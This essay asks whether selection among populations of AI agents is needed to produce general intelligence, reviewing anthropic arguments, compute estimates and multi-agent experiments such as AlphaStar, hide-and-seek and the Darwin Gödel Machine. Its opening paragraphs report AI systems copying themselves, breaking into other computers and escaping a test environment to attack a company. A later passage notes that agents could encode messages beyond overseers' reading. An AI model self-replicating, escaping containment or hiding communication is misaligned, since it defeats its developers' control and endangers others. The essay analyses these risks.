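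| Programs in Tierra | Yes, with copying errors | Yes | Competition for memory and processor time |

Müller and colleagues think the Darwin Gödel Machine is moving towards an ecosystem, because its agents rewrite their own code and get better at doing so. Boudry answers that this is breeding, because an agent's number of descendants depends largely on how it performs on standard sets of programming problems. The evidence supports him. Tierra is a real ecosystem, but its programs are tiny and run inside a closed simulation.

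An AI system can escape control without evolving. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or broke into other computers and installed copies there. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, and Hintze's argument implies that exact copies would not evolve. A reader of *What Does AI Want?* raised the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. That incident counts against Boudry's description of today's AI as totally domesticated, because the developer had lost control of what its agents did. But it would have started natural selection only if altered copies had kept multiplying at different rates.

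Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose testing each deployment for the missing conditions for selection by checking whether the system can start new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in later instances, whether it can alter them, whether something such as user engagement or evasion favours some versions, and whether it can reach outside resources such as rented computers. Their example, Continual Harness, lets an agent rewrite its own prompt, skills and memory during one long run. This produces lasting variation, but a single agent is not a population. It could become one if its developers let it launch copies that kept their own changes and paid for their own computing. Rana and Singh would therefore prohibit agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision.

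## The argument from human evolution to artificial minds

Tierra's self-copying programs evolved parasites but nothing like a mind. Natural selection among animals did eventually produce human minds, and several philosophers and computer scientists have treated this as evidence that people can make artificial ones. Some conclude that selection among many agents can produce an intelligent individual. Others think that a collection of agents can itself be a mind, or that a single mind can consist of competing parts. Human evolution directly supports only the first claim, so the other two need separate evidence.

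If selection produced intelligence in individual humans, then it was sufficient to do so, at least under conditions like Earth's. That does not make selection necessary, since engineers might find another route, or efficient, since it took billions of years. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the situation to flight because birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Airliners fly by a different method, with wings that do not flap.

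### The premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that since evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can probably produce it too before long, by which he means within centuries. He reasons that engineers should be much faster because they have foresight, which evolution lacked. He allows for events that could prevent it, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

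For someone who wants to repeat the process on a computer, the argument has four premises:

1. Blind selection produced human intelligence.
2. A computer can reproduce the features of that process that mattered.
3. The success was not a fluke.
4. People can afford the computation.

Chalmers strengthens the claim about blind selection by specifying that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who rejects the claim then has to believe in supernatural intervention, nonmechanical processes, or extraordinary luck. However, an adult physicist depends on thousands of years of culture as well as on genes, so a perfect rerun of genetic evolution might produce only the equivalent of a Stone Age infant.

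Whether a computer can reproduce the evolution of intelligence depends partly on what counts as intelligence. Chalmers measures it by behaviour, so the argument does not require a simulated mind to be conscious. The environment is a harder problem. Animals evolved in a physical world that nobody had to simulate, and simulating one particle by particle would take an infeasible amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom think it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that copies nature most closely. Engineers could use mathematical problems or simple games that reward reasoning directly. That seems plausible, but no one has shown how simple such an environment can be.

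Besides artificial evolution, Chalmers considers three other routes: simulating a brain neuron by neuron, writing a program by hand (which he doubts will work) and machine learning. Shulman and Bostrom accordingly distinguish two versions of the argument. In the version about evolutionary algorithms, engineers repeat the search, so all four premises matter. In the version about problem difficulty, engineers may use any method, and the reasoning is that a problem blind selection solved without great luck cannot be extremely hard for them. This version avoids the question of how much computation repeating the search would take, but it requires some independent confidence in engineers, and someone with enough of that confidence would not need the argument from evolution.

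Both versions fail if human intelligence was a fluke.

### What our own existence shows

Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a possibility that Shulman and Bostrom call Hard Intelligence. In both cases, everyone who wonders about the odds lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Because of this observation selection effect, we cannot infer from our own existence how likely intelligence was to evolve. If it was extremely unlikely, a computer that repeated the whole of Earth's evolution once would almost certainly not produce it.

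Philosophers dispute how much anyone can conclude from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the problem with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know this, find that your room is one of the first ten, and have to judge how the coin landed.

Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, such as all the people God created. After heads, all of them are in the first ten rooms, but after tails only one in a hundred is. Finding yourself in one of those rooms therefore favours heads by 100 to 1. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers, which favours tails by 100 to 1 before you look at the number on your door. The room number then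 cancels this exactly, so you should think heads and tails equally likely.

Suppose intelligence arises on either one living planet in ten or one in a million. You initially think these equally likely, and the universe is large enough to contain some observers either way. Under SSA, with all evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, your existence is no evidence for either hypothesis, because every member of the class lives on a planet where intelligence arose. Under SIA, the one-in-ten hypothesis becomes 100,000 times as likely as the other, because it implies 100,000 times as many observers. The factor against Hard Intelligence would be so large that no realistic biological evidence could overcome it.

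Under SIA, we can therefore keep the premise that our evolution was no fluke, but the same rule requires anyone who gives any chance at all to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it. SIA also does not favour the hypotheses on which intelligence evolves most easily. If intelligence usually appeared early in a planet's history, few observers would find themselves, as we do, on a planet where it took 4.5 billion years. SSA has a weakness too, since its answer depends on which class of observers you choose. If you count only people who know they are in the first ten rooms, the coin toss goes back to even odds.

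It is hard to be comfortable with a rule that settles a biological question using almost no biological evidence. Anyone uneasy with it has to look for evidence that our existence alone does not guarantee.

### Crows and octopuses

Observers will always find that their own ancestors evolved intelligence, but they won't necessarily find that other animals did. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with echolocation. If you think echolocation is equally likely to exist on 1% or 100% of planets like ours, then finding bats on Earth favours the higher figure by 100 to 1, because people could have evolved without bats.

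Intelligence in other lineages is evidence of the same kind. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The line leading to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a small bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. The path from a simple nervous system to a brain capable of complex learning therefore cannot have needed an astonishing accident, unless the accident happened in an ancestor that all these animals share.

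That exception matters. Eyes evolved many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that nervous systems evolved only once, and they thought it possible that early neurons were extraordinarily hard to design. This possibility is now less worrying for AI, because artificial networks have since learned a great deal using very simple units.

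The step from crow-level to human-level intelligence is harder to assess, since humans are the only living species to have taken it. This is only weak evidence that the step is difficult, because the first species with advanced technology may occupy the niche and prevent others from evolving. Observers would then usually find themselves alone even if the step were easy. A crow's brain may also work in a way that cannot be extended to human-level thought, just as a chess program can beat every human player without being a step towards writing novels.

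### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of human evolution that intelligence like ours is rare. Humans appeared roughly 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and current estimates suggest that Earth will remain habitable for about another billion. If intelligence typically evolved in much less time than a planet stays habitable, we should expect to have arrived much earlier. It would be a coincidence if the typical time matched the time available. But if the typical time is far longer, intelligence evolves on only a few lucky planets, and it tends to appear late in their habitable period.

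He attributed the rarity to a few "hard steps", each with an expected waiting time that is long compared with the planet's habitable life. The chance of completing *n* such steps by time *t* is roughly proportional to *tⁿ*. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period *T*, the share that has succeeded by time *t* is therefore

(t/T)ⁿ.

If Earth took 4.4 billion years out of 5.5 billion, *t*/*T* is 0.8. With one hard step, 80% of successful planets would have succeeded at least as early as ours. With seven steps, the share would be 21%, the figure Shulman and Bostrom take from the economist Robin Hanson. With a hundred, it would be about one in five billion. So the number of hard steps is probably small.

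However, the formula has no term for how hard each step is. Hanson compares the steps to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error. Suppose there are five locks, with expected times from 0.01 to 100 hours, and you hear only about people who opened all of them within an hour. In those successful runs, the three hardest locks would take about the same time, so you could not tell them apart by their times. Even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take only a fraction of an hour in such a run.

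Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This makes a long series of lucky improvements in the human brain unlikely, but the one remaining step could still have been arbitrarily improbable. We also cannot detect evolutionary dead ends from the timing. Perhaps most planets quickly evolve a type of nervous system that can never support human-level thought, and animals that have it then fill every niche. No observers would evolve on those planets, and the timing would look normal to observers on the few planets that avoided the dead end.

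The same caution applies to the origin of life. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) points out that life's early appearance on Earth does not show that life starts easily. If later steps are slow, only planets where life began early have time to produce observers.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) reject Carter's starting point in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They argue that Earth itself may have caused the delay, because early conditions such as the lack of oxygen could not have supported humans or some of their necessary predecessors. If a planet's air took 4 billion years to become breathable and intelligence reliably evolved half a billion years later, intelligence would arrive after 4.5 billion years without any luck.

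Mills and colleagues also argue that a step that seems to have happened only once need not be improbable. Other occurrences may have left no trace. Plants and algae owe their ability to photosynthesise to an ancient cell that took in a bacterium, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had acquired its own photosynthetic structures separately, about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would not know they had existed. In other cases, the first organisms with a new ability may have outcompeted any that evolved it later. Mills and colleagues present their account as a testable alternative to Carter's and do not claim to have refuted him.

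Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, defend the opposite view but name only two dominant obstacles, the genetic code and symbolic language. Each requires a code and something that can interpret it, and the code and its interpreter are of little use without each other. Cells, for example, use instructions in their genes to build the machinery that reads those genes. A population has to get both parts working together at once, and in a game-theoretic analysis the route to this state can be very narrow, with small deviations leading away from it. The analysis explains how such a step could be hard but does not measure how hard either step was, and Prokopenko and colleagues describe their larger thesis as a conjecture.

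For artificial minds, it matters which step was hard. If it was the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can ignore it, because computers do not need cells. They can also ignore the origin of language if they let their systems learn from human language. They would have to repeat the lucky step only if they tried to evolve minds from scratch in a world without people, so a fluke in our past would badly damage the plan to rerun evolution but barely affect other routes to AI.

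### The cost of the search

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons to estimate how much computation it would take to repeat evolution. The world contains about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons, and they multiplied this by ten to account for all other animals. Simulating one second of a neuron's activity takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations with a very simple model, over a million with more detailed models, and thousands of times more again with the most detailed.

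They calculated that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to compress a billion years of this into one year. (The lower figure seems too low. At 1,000 operations per neuron per second, the total would be 10³⁷, and even the most abstract models they mention, which need as little as one, would require 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶ operations per second.

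In a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra put the total at about 10⁴¹ operations. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any one time over around a billion years, and that the average one had roughly the computing power of a nematode worm, about 10,000 operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom's neuron count, with 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, would give about 3 × 10⁴⁴. The difference comes almost entirely from the amount of computing attributed to small animals, which nobody knows well.

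Published estimates for the largest training runs of 2025 are around 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's total is 200 trillion times larger. If the largest run grew fivefold every year, it would reach that total in about 20 years.

These totals omit the computation needed to simulate an environment, which could be large. But the search they describe was very inefficient. Much of selection acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and mutation kept producing variants that had always been lethal. Intelligence also uses energy and slows growth, so selection often acted against it. An engineer could reward intelligence directly and make the tests gradually harder. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such inefficiencies could reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they know of no good way to narrow this down. A reduction of 15 orders of magnitude would bring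 Cotra's total within reach of a 2025 training run, while a reduction of 5 would leave it far out of reach. The premise that people have enough computing power for the search is therefore undecided.

The estimates also apply only to people who want to repeat evolution. An engineer who trains a network by backpropagation uses a different search method, so the computation needed to repeat evolution is a poor guide to how much that method needs.

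### Problems that agents set one another

Much of an animal's environment consists of other animals, which are also changing. The argument so far leaves this out, because it treats the environment as a test that each organism passes or fails. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), Leibo, Hughes and colleagues suggest that changes in other animals kept creating new problems for organisms to adapt to.

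Leibo and colleagues ask the reader to imagine Go with only one player, who places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and once the player discovers this, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who places white stones, makes the game deep enough to occupy people for thousands of years. AI researchers face what Leibo and colleagues call the "problem problem", which is that agents stop improving once they have mastered their environment, and building new environments by hand takes a lot of work. An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that agents create for one another as they adapt. Each agent only has to keep improving its results. As its rivals change, its old behaviour stops working and it has to try something new.

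Competition also keeps the difficulty about right. If a beginner played only against a grandmaster and won one game in a million, each result would carry about 0.00002 bits of information. A beginner playing a copy of itself wins half the time, so each result carries a full bit, and both players then improve together.

Cooperation can produce a similar sequence, in which solving each problem creates another at a higher level. Suppose villagers share a pasture and each gains by grazing too many animals. They can appoint someone to punish offenders, but then each villager would prefer that others pay for the enforcement, and somebody has to watch the enforcer.

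Leibo and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this idea. A population can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, learning and forgetting the same tricks. Interaction alone is also not enough by their account, since all animals compete, yet only humans have gone on accumulating inventions. They attribute the difference to our long cultural memory. In one of their proposed feedback loops, inventions support a larger population, and a larger population is less likely to lose an invention when the only person who knows it dies. In another, groups punish violent members, which over generations makes people more tolerant. Tolerance helps language to develop, and language makes it easier to agree on whom to punish.

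Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, list more of the missing ingredients. They look for "compounding innovation", in which each discovery makes further discoveries possible. In their account, crowding and arms races push animals to find new behaviour, and lasting relationships reward the ability to predict, help and deceive particular individuals. Language then lets a group store knowledge outside any one brain, so brain size no longer limits what the group can know. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that multi-agent algorithms had not achieved compounding innovation, and that in purely competitive two-player games, agents run out of new strategies as they become skilled. They expect a system that combines all the ingredients to do better, but have not built one.

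Octopuses are a problem for the strongest form of this view. They are largely solitary, so rivalry and friendship within a group cannot be necessary for their level of intelligence, though they do have evolutionary arms races with their predators and prey. The social explanation is more convincing for what people have and octopuses lack, above all language and accumulated knowledge.

In *Multi-agent safety*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that human evolution is a very good reason to take seriously the possibility of reaching AGI by training many agents in large simulated worlds. If engineers rewarded agents for gathering virtual food, then to get more of it than their rivals, the agents might form coalitions, invent ways to communicate or work out the physics of their world. The engineers would care about those abilities, not the food. Ngo compares this with human history, in which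 evolution gave people general abilities, such as abstraction and long-term memory, that now let them learn a modern job in a few years. The experiments in the next section address whether agents trained this way acquire general abilities.

### Groups as minds

Leibo and colleagues also make the bolder claim that communities and cultures are the truly intelligent units, and credit them with achievements such as the moon landings. No astronaut could have built the rocket, and nobody at NASA understood every part of it. But the people involved were intelligent before they joined the project. Their success shows that organisation can multiply intelligence, but not that a group can have a mind when its members do not.

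In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) suggests that an AGI made up of many communicating systems might be easier for people to understand if there were a limit on how much the systems could send one another. Donald Hobson, a commenter, replied that the systems would then compress their messages until the messages looked like random noise to anyone without the key. Hobson also doubted that there is a sharp line between one AI and many. Two systems may be exact copies, may share weights but have different memories, or may have been trained separately. One test he proposed is to cut every cable between two sets of computers. If both sides still act as if they have goals, there is a case for counting them as separate agents.

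In 2025, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a "patchwork" AGI, in which general ability first appears in a network of narrower agents with complementary skills. To see why this could work, suppose that a task has a legal, a financial and a programming part, and that each of three agents succeeds 90% of the time in its own field and 10% of the time in the others. One agent alone completes the task less than 1% of the time. Together they complete it 73% of the time, if each part goes to the right agent and both handovers between agents succeed. If each handover fails one time in five, the figure drops to 47%. Much of the network's ability therefore depends on how well it is organised.

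Engineers could assemble the network deliberately, or companies could create it by buying services from one another's agents, so this possibility does not depend on evolution. But evolution does suggest one difficulty. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues observe that when organisms merge into a tightly integrated whole, the parts usually become simpler. Some ants and bees in specialised castes, for instance, have smaller brains. Simpler parts are easier to control but less useful. Human societies have avoided the worst of this trade-off because people can belong to several groups and move between them.

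A separate idea is that one mind consists of competing parts. A developing brain produces more cells than it needs and keeps those that form useful connections. Circuits inside an artificial network can also compete to reduce the same error, and some researchers have built agents out of smaller agents that compete for credit. Such competition may be important to how minds work, but it can happen inside a single network, so it is not a reason to train a population of networks.

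### One network and a library

The most obvious objection to the multi-agent route is that engineers have already produced broad abilities without it. They trained single networks to predict text, and those networks learned to translate, write programs and answer questions on most subjects. Ngo himself remarked that GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on text, was the closest system at the time to his picture of general pretraining followed by a little extra learning.

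Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues reply that human cultural evolution produced the data used to train language models. Billions of evolved, competing and cooperating people wrote the text or passed on the ideas in it, so a language model did not become capable in isolation.

The reply is right about where the abilities came from, and it weakens any claim that these models show how easily intelligence can arise from nothing. But it does not show that engineers need a population now. A student who learns calculus from a textbook depends on Newton and Leibniz but does not have to repeat their lives or their ancestors' evolution. If a population of minds was necessary, one has already existed, and engineers can train models on what it wrote.

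The remaining dispute is about how a model could go beyond the human knowledge it was trained on. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that a model trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics, could not have predicted its outcome. That seems correct, but the model lacked an experiment rather than other agents to interact with. A single system with access to a laboratory could have shone light through two slits. Reinforcement learning already lets one model produce new attempts at problems and learn from the ones that pass a test.

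They answer that a lone agent tends to find a routine that works and then stop exploring, so it no longer produces anything new to learn from. This often happens in small worlds that never change. Mathematics and the physical world are large and hard to exhaust, so a single agent might keep finding new problems there for a long time. It would still have to choose which ones to work on. A scientific community makes that choice partly through rivalry, as groups try to improve on or disprove each other's published results.

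## Experiments with many competing or cooperating agents

Experiments can partly answer whether engineers need a population of agents or just one agent with enough hard problems. Researchers have trained agents against one another in games, let programs evolve in simulated worlds, and had thousands of copies of a language model work on a single theorem. Most of these projects succeeded at something, but it is harder to say how much of the success came from having a population.

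A program that plays against a copy of itself has an opponent but only one set of weights, so there is nothing to select between. Training several networks together adds variety, and selection begins when researchers copy some of the networks and drop others. To find out whether the opponent, the variety or the selection mattered, they run an ablation, in which they remove one and leave everything else in place.

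### Capture the flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018; the work appeared in *Science* in 2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents together to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two players try to carry off each other's flag on a map that changes every game. The agents received only the screen's pixels and the points they scored.

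A game lasts five minutes, or 4,500 actions, and ends in a win, a loss or a draw. An agent that trained against itself on that result alone learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent internal rewards for 13 events, such as picking up the opponents' flag. Training by gradients changed the agent's weights so that it earned more of these rewards.

The rewards evolved through population-based training. When a weaker agent copied a stronger one's weights and settings, it also copied the internal rewards, occasionally with a random change, usually of 20% up or down. So the agents learned to play through gradient training, using rewards shaped by selection on wins. Early in training the agents got a large reward for picking up the flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a flag both doubled.

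Teams of two trained agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two people. Accuracy helped, as the agents hit with 80% of their shots and people with 48%, but the agents still won more often when Jaderberg and colleagues reduced their accuracy to a human level. After six hours of practice, two professional game testers consistently beat the agents on one fixed map by working out the routes the agents usually took and avoiding them, but the testers won only a quarter of their games on changing maps.

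The ablations include a test in a variant without opponents, where two copies of an agent simply fetch as many flags as they can. None of these agents had trained on it:

| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| One agent trained against itself, with the game's standard points as rewards | 9 |
| Population, with the same points | 14 |
| Population, with evolved rewards | 23 |
| Population, with evolved rewards and a new network design | 37 |

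The agents that scored 9, 14 and 23 share a network design, so the population accounts for the rise from 9 to 23. The new design added another 14 flags, as much as the population had. But the population gave each agent varied teammates and opponents, tuned the training settings, and, with thirty learners, gathered more experience than one learner would. The ablations do not separate these effects.

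The skills carried over to new maps, other team sizes and human teammates. But all of these tests were in the same game, so they give little evidence about whether the agents had acquired any general ability.

### The AlphaStar league

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), its agent was the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that the agent placed above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

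Strategies in StarCraft can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that trains only against its latest self may forget how to beat an older strategy. *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (KDnuggets, 2019) describes DeepMind's remedy, a league of agents. From time to time, each learning agent adds a frozen copy of itself to the league. The main agents train against themselves and all these past players. Other agents, called exploiters, look for weaknesses in either the main agents or the league as a whole. An exploiter that relies on one odd trick might do badly against people, but it gives the main agents practice against that trick. After adding a copy to the league, an exploiter can return to its starting weights and look for another weakness.

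DeepMind trained twelve agents at once for 44 days, which left almost 900 frozen players in the league. These players no longer learned and had no descendants. Unlike in capture the flag, weak agents did not copy the weights of strong ones. All the improvement came from gradient training, and the population supplied the opponents.

All the agents started from a network that had learned to imitate human games. DeepMind (2019) reported that in an earlier version, imitation alone beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games. In the final version, the imitation network ranked above about 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning and the league together raised this to 99.8%, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of the league alone.

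DeepMind's smaller ablations come closer to one. Main agents became stronger when they had exploiters to train against, which is good evidence that a varied set of opponents helps in a game like this. But agents trained without any human games were far weaker, a much larger loss than removing the exploiters caused. The league improved on strategies that a population of people had already invented. The published tests covered only StarCraft, so they don't show whether any of the skill would transfer.

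### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that learned to play hide-and-seek without human games to imitate. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a simulated space with boxes, ramps and walls. At each moment, every hider gained 1 point if the seekers could see none of the hiders and lost 1 if they could see any. The seekers received the opposite reward. No agent was rewarded for touching an object.

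At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together into shelters and locking them in place. Another 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to climb over the walls, and 10 million games after that the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end there. But after 380 million games in all, the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then "surfing" the box to the shelter, which a quirk in the simulated physics allowed. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

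The hide-and-seek experiment is the clearest demonstration of an autocurriculum, but it involved no selection and no population of different learners. Every hider and seeker ran the same network, which was trained with gradients on all of their games. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own network instead, the agents needed more games but went through the same six stages. The stages therefore depended on competition, but not on having different competitors.

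For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents without opponents and rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar situations. When the reward counted only the positions of the boxes, the agents moved the boxes a lot. When it counted everything the agents could observe, they moved the boxes much less, because they had many other ways to find something new. Competition led agents to useful objects without anyone specifying which ones were useful.

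The skills transferred only weakly. Baker and colleagues devised five new tasks with the same objects and retrained the agents on each. Experience of hide-and-seek gave a slight advantage in three of them: returning to a starting point after locking a box, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. In counting hidden objects, it was slightly worse than experience of exploration. In building a shelter, which hiders had practised, the agents reached the same final score as agents starting from random weights, but more slowly. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse. They acknowledge that this environment probably has no seventh stage.

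### Worlds of evolving programs

Researchers in artificial life have tried to build worlds in which evolution continues indefinitely. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray created around 1990, the first organism was a program of 80 instructions that copied itself. Random errors altered the copies, and the computer removed old or faulty programs when memory filled up. There were no gradients, and nobody scored the programs. Parasites soon evolved that had about 45 instructions, too few to contain any copying code, and reproduced by running their neighbours' code. Some hosts became immune, and others used the parasites' processor time for themselves.

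But the novelty levelled off. Russell Standish measured the complexity of organisms from a run of Tierra and found in 2003 that it had not increased, although the programs had grown longer. Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard had found something similar in 1998 in another artificial world, Echo, when they measured how quickly new variants arose and persisted because they were useful. This measure stayed within bounds in Echo, whereas in the fossil record it kept growing over hundreds of millions of years.

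Avida, a descendant of Tierra, adds rewards that the experimenter chooses. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues gave programs extra processor time for performing logical operations on numbers. The most complex of these was EQU, which compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they match. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations were also rewarded, but in none of 50 when only EQU was.

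Both sets of populations had mutation, inheritance and thousands of competing programs, but only one was rewarded for intermediate steps. Without those rewards, selection could not favor programs that were partway to a solution, as in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation with learning removed. A population is therefore not enough by itself, at least at this scale. This may also help explain why Tierra stalled. Once its programs have found efficient ways to get memory and processor time, its world may offer few further problems that a slightly better program could solve.

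### Competing parts of one mind

Selection can also act on the parts of a single problem-solver. In the late 1990s the computer scientist Eric Baum built a system called the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. It consists of many small programs, or agents, that buy and sell the right to act on a problem. Each agent examines the current state of the problem and bids. The highest bidder pays the previous owner of the right, takes some actions, and then sells the right in the next auction. The agent that owns the right when the problem is solved receives the reward.

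Suppose the reward is 10. One agent buys control for 4 and improves the position. A second agent buys control from the first for 7, finishes the job and collects the reward. Each makes a profit of 3. If the first agent had made the position worse, nobody would have offered more than 2, and it would have lost money. The price passes credit back from the final reward to the earlier steps that made it possible. The system uses selection rather than gradients. Agents that grow rich produce mutated copies of themselves, and those that lose their money disappear.

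Baum and Igor Durdanovic tested the machine on stacking coloured blocks to match a target. Starting from random code, it learned to solve nearly all problems with stacks of 200 blocks, while competing methods got no further than 8. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube. These results are evidence that selection among simple agents can produce a system that solves problems none of them could solve alone. They show less clearly how much the market contributed, because the competing methods differed in many other ways. The tasks were also narrow, and nobody has produced a broadly capable system this way.

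More recently, some researchers have looked for a society inside a single language model. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. They used another language model as a judge to read R1's reasoning on 8,262 problems. They found many more questions and answers, changes of perspective and reconciled disagreements than in text from DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same base without the reasoning training, even when the texts were equally long. The judge also divided the reasoning into "voices" with different personalities. In one chemistry problem it identified five, including a sceptical one that rechecked assumptions.

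Kim and colleagues validated the judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It estimated the number of speakers well, and with two speakers it assigned 82% of the words correctly. The judge can therefore separate speakers when a text has several, but this doesn't show that a model's reasoning has several, since one person working alone might also write "Wait, that can't be right" in a notebook.

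An intervention gives stronger evidence that the conversational style matters. In an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Kim and colleagues found a pattern of activity associated with words like "Oh!" in conversation. When they strengthened it, accuracy on the Countdown puzzle rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they reversed it, accuracy fell to 23.8%. But strengthening the pattern also made the model check its results much more often, which explains part of the gain without assuming a society of agents inside the model. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern gave accuracy only about 4 percentage points higher than strengthening a randomly chosen non-conversational one, so most of the improvement seems specific to this one pattern.

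Kim and colleagues also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown, rewarding only correct answers and the correct format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and the model began to question and contradict itself, although this was not rewarded. Attempts to reconcile the conflicting views hardly increased. The model learned faster when it was first fine-tuned on dialogues between several characters than on monologues, reaching 38% accuracy rather than 28% after 40 steps. The model without either kind of fine-tuning eventually caught up with the one fine-tuned on dialogues.

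Unlike the agents in the Hayek machine, the voices in DeepSeek-R1 have no money or descendants of their own. Reinforcement learning rewards the whole answer, and gradients change the one set of weights that produces every voice. Kim and colleagues have found a useful form of reasoning, and they explicitly take no side on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. Their experiments do not require the model's training to involve a population.

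### Language models that propose the mutations

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both build on the more successful changes that a language model proposes, but they differ in what reproduces.

AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, evolves programs that attempt a given task. The system gives a language model some earlier programs with their scores, the model writes a change, and an automatic test scores the result. The system keeps good and varied programs in a database to serve as parents. The language model's weights do not change during the search, so the search uses no gradients.

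One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it twice handles 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49.

In the most informative ablation, Novikov and colleagues removed inheritance by giving the language model the same starting program every time, so it could make many attempts but never build on an earlier success. Performance dropped on both problems they tested, which suggests that accumulating improvements helped the search in a way that many separate attempts did not. Performance also dropped with a weaker language model, so the quality of the proposals mattered too.

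In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents reproduce by writing the changes that create their own offspring. Becoming better at coding can therefore make an agent better at creating offspring, whereas a better program for multiplying matrices is no better at writing programs. An agent here is the code around a language model, including its tools and instructions, and the model stays the same. Jenny Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that after 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that generates several solutions and chooses among them.

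Zhang and colleagues ran two ablations. In one, the original agent wrote all the changes, so later agents never used their improvements to make further ones. In the other, each new agent replaced its parent, so there was no archive of earlier agents. Both versions did worse than the full system, and the one without an archive soon stopped improving. The archive is the system's population, so the second ablation directly tests the value of keeping one. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their own parents, and a rule that always built on the current leader might have discarded them.

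Picking the highest scorer among many variants partly selects for luck. On 200 problems, an agent that solves 20% on average has a standard error of at most 2.8 percentage points. The best of 80 equally good agents would score about 27% by luck alone, roughly 2.4 standard errors above the average. Luck therefore doesn't explain most of the rise to 50%.

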